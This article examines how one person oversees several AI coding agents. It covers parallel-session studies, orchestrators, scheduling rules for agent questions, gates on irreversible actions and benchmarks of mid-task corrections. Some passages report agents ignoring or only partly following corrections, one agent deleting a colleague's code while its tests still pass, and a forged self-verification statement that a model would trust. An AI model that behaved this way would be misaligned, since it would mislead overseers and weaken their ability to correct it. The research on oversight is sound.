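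Eight of the 14 people usually ran three sessions, and most of the others ran between two and four. The most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one person also handed small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. The sessions were independent, with no orchestrator.

Most developers had started running parallel sessions because they disliked waiting for a single agent to finish, but managing the sessions soon filled that time. One developer who ran five or six sessions was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent. Another couldn't remember what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it.

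Long and colleagues grouped the developers' habits into five practices, which they call PILOT after the initials:

- Planning means splitting the work and preparing instructions before any agent starts. Developers often picked one main task to follow closely and others to check later.
- Isolating means keeping agents out of each other's work. Eleven of the 14 divided the code or the tasks so that no two agents would change the same thing. One developer had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
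- Logging means writing down what each agent was asked to do and what it decided. Seven developers kept text files for this, which they could also give to the next agent.
- Observing means arranging the screens so that the state of each agent is easy to see. Ten developers could see every session at a glance, while four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.
- Triaging means working out which agent needs attention now.

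In terms of the fan-out formula, planning and isolating make the agents more independent, logging shortens interaction time, and observing and triaging shorten the wait. Observing and triaging seemed to be the weakest parts of the developers' routines. Developers stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, reported an error or took unusually long. Questions and errors needed the quickest response but were also the signals developers most often missed. Many relied on small cues, such as a moving symbol that stopped when the agent did.

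Some people run more than three agents. In *A conversation about agentic AI, trust, margins of error, interfaces*, Adomaitis reports that Sverker Janson, who directs a centre for applied AI at the Swedish research institute RISE, can have seven agent terminals open at once. Adomaitis says this works but considers it a remarkably poor interface, because the terminals don't show how a decision in one affects the work in another.

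### Testing a tool for supervising agents

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a web application that runs alongside a developer's usual coding agents and supports all five practices. Its planning page uses a language model to find tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests which tasks can run together. A logging program records and summarises each session. A dashboard shows one card per task, and a card turns yellow and blinks when its agent needs an answer. The developer then opens that agent's terminal to reply.

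In August 2026, 16 developers from the same company tested ParallelPilot. All had tried parallel sessions before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each developer had 20 minutes to work on a dating app and 20 minutes on a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and just GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, for the other. Each app came with six tickets (written requests for a change). The researchers varied the order and the pairing of app and tool so that neither would favour one condition.

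| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Feeling of control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
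| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

The last four rows are the participants' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Tickets per minute rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 participants preferred ParallelPilot to their current setup. They also thought they could comfortably supervise four agents with it in future, compared with 2.56 without it.

The peak of 3.25 agents doesn't establish how many a person can supervise, because participants may have run out of work before they ran out of attention, as with the robots and the two targets. In each app, two tickets changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so a careful plan would run at most four agents at once. Fourteen participants finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot, so their results don't show how much more they could have done.

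### Why noticing more didn't bring more control

Participants reported becoming much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel clearly more successful when they stepped in. Long and colleagues offer several explanations based on interviews after the test.

A manager who knows that an agent needs help still has to work out what help to give. For example, a yellow card shows that C has a question, but the manager may need to read the script and look at some records to answer it. Nine participants saw no difference between the two setups in how easy it was to check the agents' output, while four found it easier with ParallelPilot and three with the ordinary setup.

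Seeing the plan on the screen also encouraged people to keep the work moving. One participant felt inclined to move on to the next task and was less likely to ask an agent follow-up questions or inspect its work closely.

ParallelPilot also took over chores that some participants had been learning from. Without it, they had to piece together what an agent had been doing every time they returned to it, which refreshed their memory of the work. They did this less often when ParallelPilot summarised the work for them. One described the change as "giving up my internal representation", and another compared it to an engineer becoming a manager, with less detailed knowledge to draw on when something went wrong.

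These explanations fit what the participants said, but the study didn't test them. It compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show whether the summaries, the plan or something else affected people's sense of control. With only 16 participants, it could also have missed a modest improvement. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they switched to the ordinary setup, which would make the two conditions look more alike.

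The gain in speed also has caveats. The researchers confirmed that completed tickets matched real code changes, but they didn't ask participants to review the code systematically or merge the changes, and they didn't measure how well people caught mistakes. The 20-minute blocks were also short enough for someone to remember most of what each agent was doing. Over a full day with interruptions, the logs might be more useful than in the test, and losing familiarity with the code might do more harm.

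Despite these limits, the study gives reason not to use the number of running agents as a measure of oversight. ParallelPilot let people run about one more agent and finish more work, but there is no good evidence that it made them better at correcting an agent.

### Supervising through an orchestrator

One person can handle far more work if other agents do most of the supervising. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes such an arrangement. Oskar Groth is the only person at Cindori, a company that makes Mac apps. Until the summer of 2026, he ran several agents side by side, copied information between them and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

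Groth now has one orchestrator for each area of the business, including marketing, customer support and two of the apps. The orchestrators delegate all the work, starting a separate session for each result he wants, such as a repaired feature. Each session works on its own copy of the code, and a fresh agent reviews the changes before they go into the product. A higher-level orchestrator follows up on stalled work and sends Groth a summary each morning of the decisions he needs to make.

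Over two weeks in September and October, the company's projects received 5,001 commits (saved sets of code changes). One app, Backdrop, received 2,028 of them, more than it had received in the previous five years. Another app, Sensei, had 662 pull requests (proposed changes) accepted in five days.

The commit counts exaggerate the difference, because Groth used to work for a day or more before saving a commit. They also don't show how many agents ran at the same time or how many mistakes got into the apps. But Groth can't have examined each change closely, because Sensei alone accepted about 132 pull requests a day, and spending five minutes on each would have taken 11 hours.

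Groth is therefore doing a different job from the operators in the drone experiment. Cummings and Mitchell counted a drone as supervised when the operator noticed its problem and corrected its course. In the ParallelPilot test, participants set up each session, answered its questions and accepted its result. Groth sets priorities and answers the questions the orchestrators send him, while agents check the code. Adomaitis defends a similar approach, comparing it to that of an experienced manager who can't read every email in the organisation but can sense when a project is going wrong. In this view, control means having signals good enough to act on and being able to stop and look closely when a decision calls for it.

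Groth names six orchestrators that he mainly talks to, one for each of five areas and one above them. That is within the range of three to eight sessions that the developers at Microsoft managed at their busiest. The orchestrators have a long neglect time because they handle most problems without him. How well they do this depends heavily on the model. In the first month, when Groth used Codex, he still often opened individual sessions because the orchestrators weren't reliable enough. With the same setup in Claude Code and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, he found that they followed up on the work and brought him what he needed to decide.

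The release manager could also speak only to the orchestrator. That would cut the time spent on A and B, where mistakes do little harm. For C and D, the manager would rely on the orchestrator to recognise that it should ask about closed accounts. If it doesn't, the manager sees no question and, by the fan-out formula, appears to have time for several more agents.

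## Which agent should get attention first?

Suppose the release manager comes back from a meeting and finds that A has a question about the code, B needs the manager to decide whether a failed test matters, C is steadily converting records, and D is about to start its first mailing. The manager has to decide which agent to look at, and whose work should go first when agents compete for the same computing time, files or tools. The two answers can differ. The manager might spend the next few minutes on A's question while C has exclusive use of the database.

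### Comparing the cost of waiting

An unanswered question has a cost for every minute it waits, for instance because an agent is idle or the release slips. It also takes up some of the manager's time. Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, has a simple way to weigh the two, called the cμ rule. Here c is the cost of waiting per minute, and μ is one divided by the number of minutes the request needs:

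priority = c × μ = waiting cost per minute ÷ minutes needed

*Illustration 5.* Agent A's question costs $6 a minute until the manager has answered it, and answering takes 6 minutes. Agent B's question costs $4 a minute and takes 2 minutes. A's priority is 6 ÷ 6 = 1 and B's is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the manager should answer B first.

| Order | Cost for A | Cost for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 minutes × $6 = $36 | 8 minutes × $4 = $32 | $68 |
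| B, then A | 8 minutes × $6 = $48 | 2 minutes × $4 = $8 | $56 |

Answering B first costs less, even though A's question is more urgent. It delays A by two minutes, which costs $12, whereas answering A first delays B by six minutes, which costs $24. The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a longer list, so sorting the list by priority gives the lowest total cost. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) gives this result for a fixed batch of jobs.

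The manager's estimates can be rough. In this example, B still goes first unless delaying A's question costs more than $12 a minute, twice the original estimate. A bigger weakness is that a long question with a modest waiting cost could stay at the bottom of the list all day if new questions keep arriving. To prevent this, schedulers often raise a request's priority as it gets older.

### Holding back what can't be undone

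Now suppose D will send its first mailing in one minute. Nothing bad has happened yet, so D's current waiting cost is zero and the rule puts it last. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, describe the same flaw for jobs with deadlines. A scheduler that ranks jobs by their current waiting cost moves a job forward only after it has missed its deadline. They instead rank jobs by their expected waiting cost a little later, and look further ahead when the queue is busier. In their simulations, this did better than the other methods they tried.

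Looking ahead would move D up the list, but the manager needs five minutes to read a sample of the emails and D needs only one to send them, so even putting D first would be too late. The manager therefore has to hold D with a pause or a gate before sorting the list. D's mailing can then be ranked like any other request. If the delay costs $1 a minute, its priority is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, so it can safely wait until the manager has answered B and A.

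A manager who is still in the meeting can't put an action on hold, so the software needs a default. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long the action can still be reversed. If no reviewer can respond within that time, the software treats the action as denied. Under that rule, D's emails would stay unsent until the manager approves them.

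Sorting also can't help when there is too much to review. If 40 requests arrive every hour and each takes two minutes, the manager falls 20 minutes further behind each hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

### Agents that change while nobody is looking

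The cμ rule treats a waiting question as fixed until someone answers it. But B might repair its own test in the meantime, and C might reach the closed accounts. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among several options, and it is restless if the options change even when nobody chooses them.

The best choice depends on the combined state of all the agents, and eight agents with ten possible states each have 100 million combined states. In 1988, the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that involves assessing one agent at a time. Suppose the manager pays a charge for every minute spent on an agent. The agent is worth the attention only if the charge is low enough, and its Whittle index is the charge at which attending to it and leaving it alone are equally good. The manager goes to the agent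 with the highest index. An agent that is badly stuck can have a low index if the manager can't do much for it.

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with simulated delivery robots in a city. Each robot had to pass seven waypoints, and if it got stuck, it stayed there until an operator helped. Operators could also take over a robot that was still moving. With up to four robots and two operators, the index method came within about 13% of the best possible allocation. In larger tests with up to 25 robots, it did better than the other fast methods. The worst method sent operators only to robots that were already stuck, like a manager who responds only to alerts.

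These tests simulated the operators using probabilities. The method also requires the probability that each robot will fail with and without help, and it assumes that the robots don't affect one another. A manager doesn't know these probabilities for C, and C does affect D.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studand robots that learn from the people who help them. The software gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free. Its best method helps stuck robots first, then robots that are uncertain what to do, then robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, it leaves stuck robots alone so that supervisors can teach the others.

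Hoque and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated robots and ten simulated supervisors on three kinds of task, including walking and turning a cube by hand. It completed more tasks of each kind than the alternatives, and achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervision. In a trial with four real robot arms and two people, it was again the best, but only by a small margin. The researchers think uncertainty is a poorer signal with real people, because a person may choose any of several equally good ways to push a block. A robot that has learned from such a person looks uncertain even though nothing is wrong. Similarly, agent A may hesitate between two good names for a database field without needing help.

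### Language-model agents that share one person

Far less research covers how to divide a person's attention among language-model agents, and most of it is from 2026. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes oversight of many agents as a question of which ones deserve scrutiny. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) calculates an answer for one case, in which several agents each lack a piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or do other work. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

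Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated separately for each agent always picks the right question to answer. Their proof uses an example with three tasks, which could be buying laptops, desks and lamps. Each period of delay costs 4 for the laptops, 1 for the desks and 0.5 for the lamps. There is a 75% chance that the laptop agent can find its answer itself, and a 10% chance that the desk agent can. The lamp agent can't, because only the manager knows the answer. The table shows the expected total cost, depending on which question the manager answers first.

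| Open questions | Laptops first | Desks first | Lamps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops and desks | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| Laptops, desks and lamps | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only the laptop and desk questions are waiting, the manager should start with the laptops. If there is also a question about the lamps, the manager should start with the desks, even though nothing about the laptops or desks has changed. The laptop agent will probably find its own answer while the manager deals with the desks, which leaves the manager free to turn to the lamps. The differences are small, at under 1% in the first row and about 4% in the second, so a simple score may be good enough in practice.

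Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person's attention, and adds up these delays. In 864 small simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum. They then had a language model carry out sets of four purchasing tasks. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, the method cost 11.2% less on average than a version that ignored these delays. The saving varied widely across the ten sets, but the average was close to the predicted 9.4%. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, there was no difference.

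The "person" in this test was a script that always gave the correct answer, and the agents made no mistakes. The test therefore shows the value of coordinating questions, but not whether a real manager would benefit from such a ranking. The method also needs values for how likely each search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, the average loss stayed below 1%, but the worst case was about 10% worse than the optimum.

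They also found that an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. A manager who treats frequent questions as a fault could discourage the agents that use waiting time well.

### Which signals can the manager trust?

All these methods depend on the numbers that go into them, and the easiest source of those numbers is the agent itself. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) describes a list of each agent's task, status, latest output and urgency (low, medium or high). The list is for an orchestrator, but a manager could use the same one. However, an agent can report only the problems it recognises. If C believes that closed accounts are part of its job, it has no reason to report more than low urgency.

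A scheduler can correct for labels that are sometimes wrong. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies content moderation, where an AI model sorts posts before people review them. It shows that ranking posts by the model's label alone leads to poor schedules. The paper's rule uses the average true cost of posts with each label, calculated from how often the model confuses one type with another. Suppose that 5% of the requests labelled "low" are in fact serious and cost $20 per minute of waiting, while the rest cost $1. The average is then 0.95 × $1 + 0.05 × $20 = $1.95, so a request labelled "low" should get almost twice the weight of one that is truly low. The manager needs a record of past labelling mistakes to make this correction, and a new set of agents doesn't have one.

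Software can measure outside signals that don't depend on the agent's own judgement, such as how long an agent has been inactive, how much it has spent, or how often it repeats a command. Some of the developers that Long and colleagues interviewed checked log statistics and generated files during long tasks, and a few built small charts for numbers that were hard to read. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer had other agents look for any agent that was "hung or stuck in place". These signals work well for finding agents that have stopped, but they don't flag C, whose batches all succeed.

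More alerts won't necessarily help. An alarm that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms in a million such actions (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). People also disagree about what is risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In the same study, safety was highest when the software sent only some actions for approval, because sending all of them led to approval fatigue.

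The silent agent that is confidently wrong is the hardest case, since every signal puts it at the bottom of the list. One remedy is to rank agents by the harm they could do as well as by signs of trouble. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) borrows a method from aerospace and other safety-critical industries, which multiplies the severity of a failure by its probability and by the exposure to it. For C, exposure could mean the number of records it has changed since the manager last looked. With invented scores from 1 to 5:

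| Agent | Severity | Probability | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, tests | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| C, database | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |

C should get the next check, even though B fails more often. C's score also rises the longer the manager goes without checking it, even if C never raises an alert. The probability of an error is the least reliable part of the score, and it has to be estimated from something other than C's own confidence, such as past errors in similar jobs. The manager should also spend a few minutes on checks chosen without the scores, which is the only way to find problems the scores miss.

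### The cost of switching

Both robotics studies leave out the time a person needs to get back into an agent's work. Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors can switch instantly and always understand the situation, although their software keeps a supervisor with a robot for a minimum time to prevent frequent switching. Even a short delay can change which agent should get attention first.

*Illustration 6.* The manager has spent one minute on A's six-minute question when B's two-minute question arrives. Waiting still costs $6 a minute for A and $4 a minute for B.

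| What the manager does | Cost for A from now on | Cost for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes A first | 5 minutes × $6 = $30 | 7 minutes × $4 = $28 | $58 |
| Switches to B, then returns to A | 7 minutes × $6 = $42 | 2 minutes × $4 = $8 | $50 |
| The same, but needs 2 extra minutes to get back into A | 9 minutes × $6 = $54 | 2 minutes × $4 = $8 | $62 |

Switching saves $8 if the manager can pick up A's question where they left it. If they need two minutes to reread it, switching costs $4 more than finishing A first. The manager should usually finish a question that is nearly done, and answer several questions about the same agent together. An irreversible action is the exception, but the manager can put D's emails on hold in a few seconds without having to understand them straight away.

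The software can also reduce interruptions. Wang and colleagues penalise an agent for each question it submits, even if it later finds the answer and withdraws the question. In one of their examples, an agent asks immediately when the penalty is low, but searches three times before asking when the penalty is 8, and six times when it is 60. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies a stricter approach, a fixed limit on how often an agent may interrupt its user. Such a limit suits questions about preferences better than warnings. If D has used up its questions on the wording of the emails, it should still be able to report that it has the wrong list of customers.

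### Whose work should go first?

The other decision is about the agents' own work. Suppose the company has one test machine, and B has just started a two-hour test run on it. A then finishes an urgent repair that needs a ten-minute test. Taking the machine away from B and giving it to A is called pre-emption. A gets its result in ten minutes instead of two hours, while B has to start again or continue from a checkpoint, which is a minor setback for a test run.

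*Worse Together* (2026) includes a test environment with this kind of shortage. Several coding agents have to get their changes through the same queue, and each change must first pass its tests. Only one standard machine can run the tests, because the extra machines are offline. The order of the tests can then matter more than how fast each agent writes code.

Giving an agent a higher priority doesn't always put it first. Suppose the manager ranks C's repair of the closed accounts first, D's drafts second and B's tests last. C needs the customer table, but B has locked it while making a copy for its tests. B and D share a computer, and D's drafting program has a higher priority and uses all the processor time, so B can't finish its copy and release the lock. As a result, the most important job waits for a less important, unrelated one. This is called priority inversion. Raising C's priority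 further wouldn't help, because C is waiting for the lock, not the processor.

Programmers usually solve this with priority inheritance. While C is waiting for B's lock, B gets C's priority. This lets B run ahead of D, finish the copy and release the table, after which it returns to its original low priority. In 1997, the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft kept restarting because of a priority inversion, and engineers on Earth fixed it by turning on priority inheritance.

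The manager can apply the same idea to questions. If C can't continue until the manager has answered B, leaving B's question unanswered costs $4 a minute for B plus the cost of delaying C. If delaying C costs $10 a minute, B's priority rises from 2 to 14 ÷ 2 = 7. A list that shows each agent's urgency separately would leave C's delay out of B's priority.

An orchestrator can also cause an inversion. In *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, the orchestrator gives one agent its full attention and accepts no new requests for guidance until that session ends. This keeps the details of different agents separate, but without an exception for emergencies, a long discussion of A's variable names could delay a warning from D.

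Users have only limited ways to change the order. Linux and macOS let them lower a program's priority, which would help if D's drafting is slowing B down on the same machine, but it doesn't affect a database lock or a language model running on the provider's servers. The six actions in OpenAI's multi-agent interface don't include setting a priority, so to put C ahead of B, an orchestrator has to interrupt B or start it later. Stopping and restarting a single agent in Claude Code's scripted workflows has much the same effect. The manager can avoid some of this by deciding the order before the agents start, for example by telling the orchestrator not to let B copy the customer table until C has finished with it.

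## How well do agents take new instructions in the middle of a task?

Agents usually receive a new instruction soon after a person sends it, but they often keep using parts of the old one. In an October 2026 test, changing the conditions partway through a coding task cut the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 67% to 25%. When several agents share a job, the manager also has to make sure each agent gets the change and someone repairs the work they finished before it arrived.

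### Three ways to deliver a change

The harness can queue a new instruction until the agent's current turn ends, or insert it between two tool calls. It can also stop the agent and restart it from a checkpoint with the new instruction.

*Illustration 7.* C is converting all 50,000 customer records in one turn, again running ten 20-second batches in each tool call. The manager sends "skip the closed accounts" just as C finishes record 12,000.

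| How the harness delivers the message | Wait before C's model reads it | Records converted by then |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the turn | 12 minutes 40 seconds | 50,000 |
| Between tool calls | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 20,000 |
| After stopping C at the end of the batch | The time a restart takes | 12,000 |

Stopping is the right choice for C because every further batch adds wrong records. Someone then has to tell the restarted C about the 2,000 records it converted after its last checkpoint. If the manager only wants B to write a shorter test report, the message can wait in the queue, because stopping B would waste a long test run.

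Some products offer more than one of these routes on the same screen. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source interface for watching and steering several long-running agents. A message typed to an agent interrupts its current turn and redirects it. A user can also edit the agent's written task definition, but the agent reviews the new version only after the turn ends. A manager who corrects C's task definition could therefore assume that C is following the new version before C has reviewed it. In a user study, eight people answered questions about finished runs 38% faster with AgentGUI than with an older interface. They didn't steer any running agents, so the study doesn't show which route works better.

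Users of other products may have to experiment to find out how a correction reaches the agent. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding assistants now accept instructions during a turn, but that the exact mechanism isn't public.

### Going back to an earlier message

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a research tool built mainly at Microsoft for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. A user can pause the team and write to one agent or all of them. AGDebugger also makes restarting more precise by saving the agents' state before they process each message, so the user can return to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the team continue from there.

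Eight people with experience of language models each had 30 minutes to correct a failed run by a team of five agents. In one run, the agents had to find the 1977 New York Yankees player with the most walks and report how many at-bats he had. Participants received a list of the errors an earlier group had found. Every participant rewrote at least one message, and together they made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. Only two of the eight got the team to the right answer.

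Both successes involved changes to messages near the beginning. One change told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit has less effect because the model also reads all the earlier messages, which still reflect the original approach. Two successes are too few to establish this, and the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks on which the agents kept failing.

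Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked. A model can respond differently to the same messages on a second try, so a better result after an edit may be due to chance. Going back to an earlier message doesn't undo actions such as sending an email, so Epperson and colleagues recommend extra safeguards for irreversible actions.

### Correcting a web agent partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a larger test that measures how often an agent succeeds after a single interruption. It uses 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites, including an online shop, a map and a forum. Each task has three versions. In the first, the opening request leaves out a requirement, which a later message adds. In the second, the request contains a mistake, which the message corrects. In the third, the request includes an unnecessary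 condition, which the message withdraws.

The researchers first let an agent carry out the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from the page it had reached. The success curve shows how quickly agents recover:

SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions after the interruption ÷ all tasks

When a requirement was added mid-task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within 30. Completion rates for all six models rose quickly at first and then flattened, so agents that hadn't adapted after about ten actions rarely did so later. The table gives the results for added requirements. Its third column shows how often the agent met the full request without receiving the message adding the requirement.

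| Model | Success within 30 actions | Success without the message | Extra output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 13% | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 13% | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 8% | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 12% | 186 |
| Qwen3 | 26% | 8% | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 8% | 89 |

The number of actions hardly changed, so the extra cost came mostly from writing more text. Haiku wrote 44% more than in the run without the message, much of it on tasks it failed either way.

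In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent may acknowledge such a message but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field, and so report times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and had the map recalculate before it answered. C could fail in the same way if it replied that it would skip closed accounts but its script still used the old list.

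The curve combines the difficulty of the task with the difficulty of changing course, so it doesn't show that Opus ignored 45% of the messages. Some of these web tasks are hard for an agent even without an interruption, and Zou and colleagues didn't run the agents with the complete request from the start for comparison.

In the runs with repeated interruptions, the opening request had several faults, and each message repaired one. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Its success rate rose because it had more of the information it needed, so these results don't show that interrupting an agent more often is harmless. DeepSeek's rate fell slightly with the third message, from 21.2% to 20.6%.

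Zou and colleagues also varied when the interruption came. Opus did better with later messages, succeeding 47% of the time when the message came a fifth of the way through the run and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. They report that smaller models did worse with later messages, but their table lists identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

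### Results for newer models

All six models in InterruptBench date from 2025. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer or comparable coding systems in October 2026 and supplied the missing comparison. It let an agent work on a task, saved its state, and continued from there twice, once undisturbed and once with a change. Any difference between the two runs therefore comes from what happened after the saved point.

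All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra fell from 67% to 25% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 62% to 18%. When Astra succeeded in the undisturbed continuation, it succeeded in the changed one only 30% of the time.

Only some of these changes were new instructions. The 120 scenarios cover 12 kinds of change. Seven affect the software, such as a colleague's edit or an expired login, and three concern the goal: a new requirement, corrective feedback or a revised goal. Sometimes the agent had to discover the change by checking. The scoring was strict, since a single failed check made a continuation a failure. For newly disclosed requirements, 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded in both continuations, while Fable did so in 16% of cases and Astra in 15%. Fable's success rate was 61% when the change was a user's own edit to the code.

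An agent could pass the original tests without coping with the change. In one case, a colleague added a function while GPT-5.6 Sol was working on the same code. Sol used the function at first but deleted it during a repair, and all 39 original tests still passed.

Late changes hurt the strongest systems more than early changes did. The share of cases in which both continuations succeeded was 20 percentage points lower after late changes for Astra and 15 points lower for Fable. Opus showed the opposite pattern in InterruptBench. A likely reason is that the late message in InterruptBench supplied missing information, whereas a late change in SWE-Shift can invalidate more finished work.

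Agents do better when they can finish a turn before the next instruction arrives. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks, delivering the same final requirements in different ways. On average, the models completed 40% of tasks when they got all the requirements at once, 52% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64% when the user also reported faults between stages.

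Stages give an agent more attempts and less to handle in each one, which may explain the gain. But in *SWE-INTERACT* (June 2026), every model scored lower when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. The two tests differ in their tasks and in how the user behaves, so a manager can't assume that splitting up a request will help.

In the October study, agents handled corrections less well than new requests. On the first attempt, they implemented 77% of the requirements that contained new information. But when a stage failed its checks, the agent fully repaired it within two corrections only 15% of the time. Agents often fixed the fault the user had reported but left another requirement unmet. In addition, 11% of requirements that had worked failed a later check. A report that C has fixed the closed accounts therefore gives the release manager a reason to check the other accounts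 too.

### Why agents keep following the old instruction

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how models respond to interruptions. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers cut this text off at between 10% and 90% of its usual length, inserted a message, and let the model continue. They used mathematics and programming problems, and tested mostly models that anyone can download, because the makers of closed models don't let outsiders edit the reasoning.

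The researchers tried three kinds of message. One ended the reasoning and required an answer, another was an instruction to hurry, and a third changed the problem. To test the third kind, they gave the model an altered problem and then used the message to restore the original, so a model that ignored the message would get the wrong answer. Late changes reduced accuracy by up to 60%, and instructions to hurry reduced it by up to 30% on hard problems.

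Wu and colleagues named three failures:

- Reasoning leakage happens when a model has to stop reasoning but continues inside its answer. Some answers were ten times as long as usual, and in programming tasks the reasoning appeared in comments in the code.
- Panic happens when a model told to hurry gives up reasoning almost immediately and answers wrongly.
- Self-doubt happens when a model questions the new information and returns to the original problem. In one example, the user corrected a range of scores from 0–y to 1–y. The model noted that the original statement gave a different range and began to debate which was right.

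Self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors after a problem was changed. The researchers reduced it by adding a short statement, written as if by the model, that the model had verified the update came from the user. This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only part of it on the harder problems. An agent that trusts any such statement would also trust a forged one, so the harness would have to verify who sent the message.

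A product would normally deliver the correction as a separate message from the user. Wu and colleagues found that models did better with such a message than with an unexplained insertion into their reasoning, so the largest losses may overstate the problem in ordinary use. Continuing also tended to take less reasoning than starting again. The original study appeared in October 2025. A later version adds a rough imitation of the test with GPT-5.4 Mini, in which all three failures occurred.

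A model can also act on a new instruction and still give the answer to the old one. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in small search agents. In one example, an agent has identified a basketball player's team when the user asks how many countries that team has played in. The agent finds the number but replies with the team's name. Training on searches with interruptions raised one small model's accuracy from 11% to 31% without making it worse at ordinary questions. This suggests agents can learn to follow new instructions in the middle of a task, though these models are far smaller than those in commercial coding tools.

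Agents complete fewer tasks as replaced and withdrawn instructions accumulate. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, gave eight models the same final task either directly or through a conversation in which the user replaced and withdrew requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when given them directly, 34% after a few changes and 18% after many. Conversation length wasn't the main cause of the drop. Scores averaged 0.73 in equally long conversations without changes, close to the 0.78 for a single request, but 0.47 in those with changes. The hardest conversations contained far more reversals than most managers would send, and the changes came between turns rather than during them.

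Shortening the conversation didn't reliably help, because a summary can keep both the old requirement and its replacement. The average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47 when software maintained a list of the current requirements, and to 0.55 when a perfect list was supplied. The manager can do something similar by sending C the complete current instruction, including which accounts to convert, which to skip and what to do about those already converted. If the manager only sends "skip the closed accounts", C has to work out how much of the old instruction still applies.

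### When the customer list changes

With several agents, even a perfectly worded correction can reach the wrong agents, or reach them in the wrong order.

*Illustration 8.* While C and D are working, the sales department tells the manager that 3,000 of the 50,000 customers have contracts that fix their plan name, so they must keep the old one. C has converted 20,000 records. D has written emails to 10,000 of the customers in those records and, with the manager's approval, sent the first 1,000. The customers with these contracts are spread evenly, so 6% of this work is wrong.

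| Agent | What it needs to know | Finished work that is now wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The new list, for its plan and any replacement agents | Its instructions to C and D | Replace the instructions |
| A | That old and new plan names will both remain in use | Any code that accepts only new names | Change the code |
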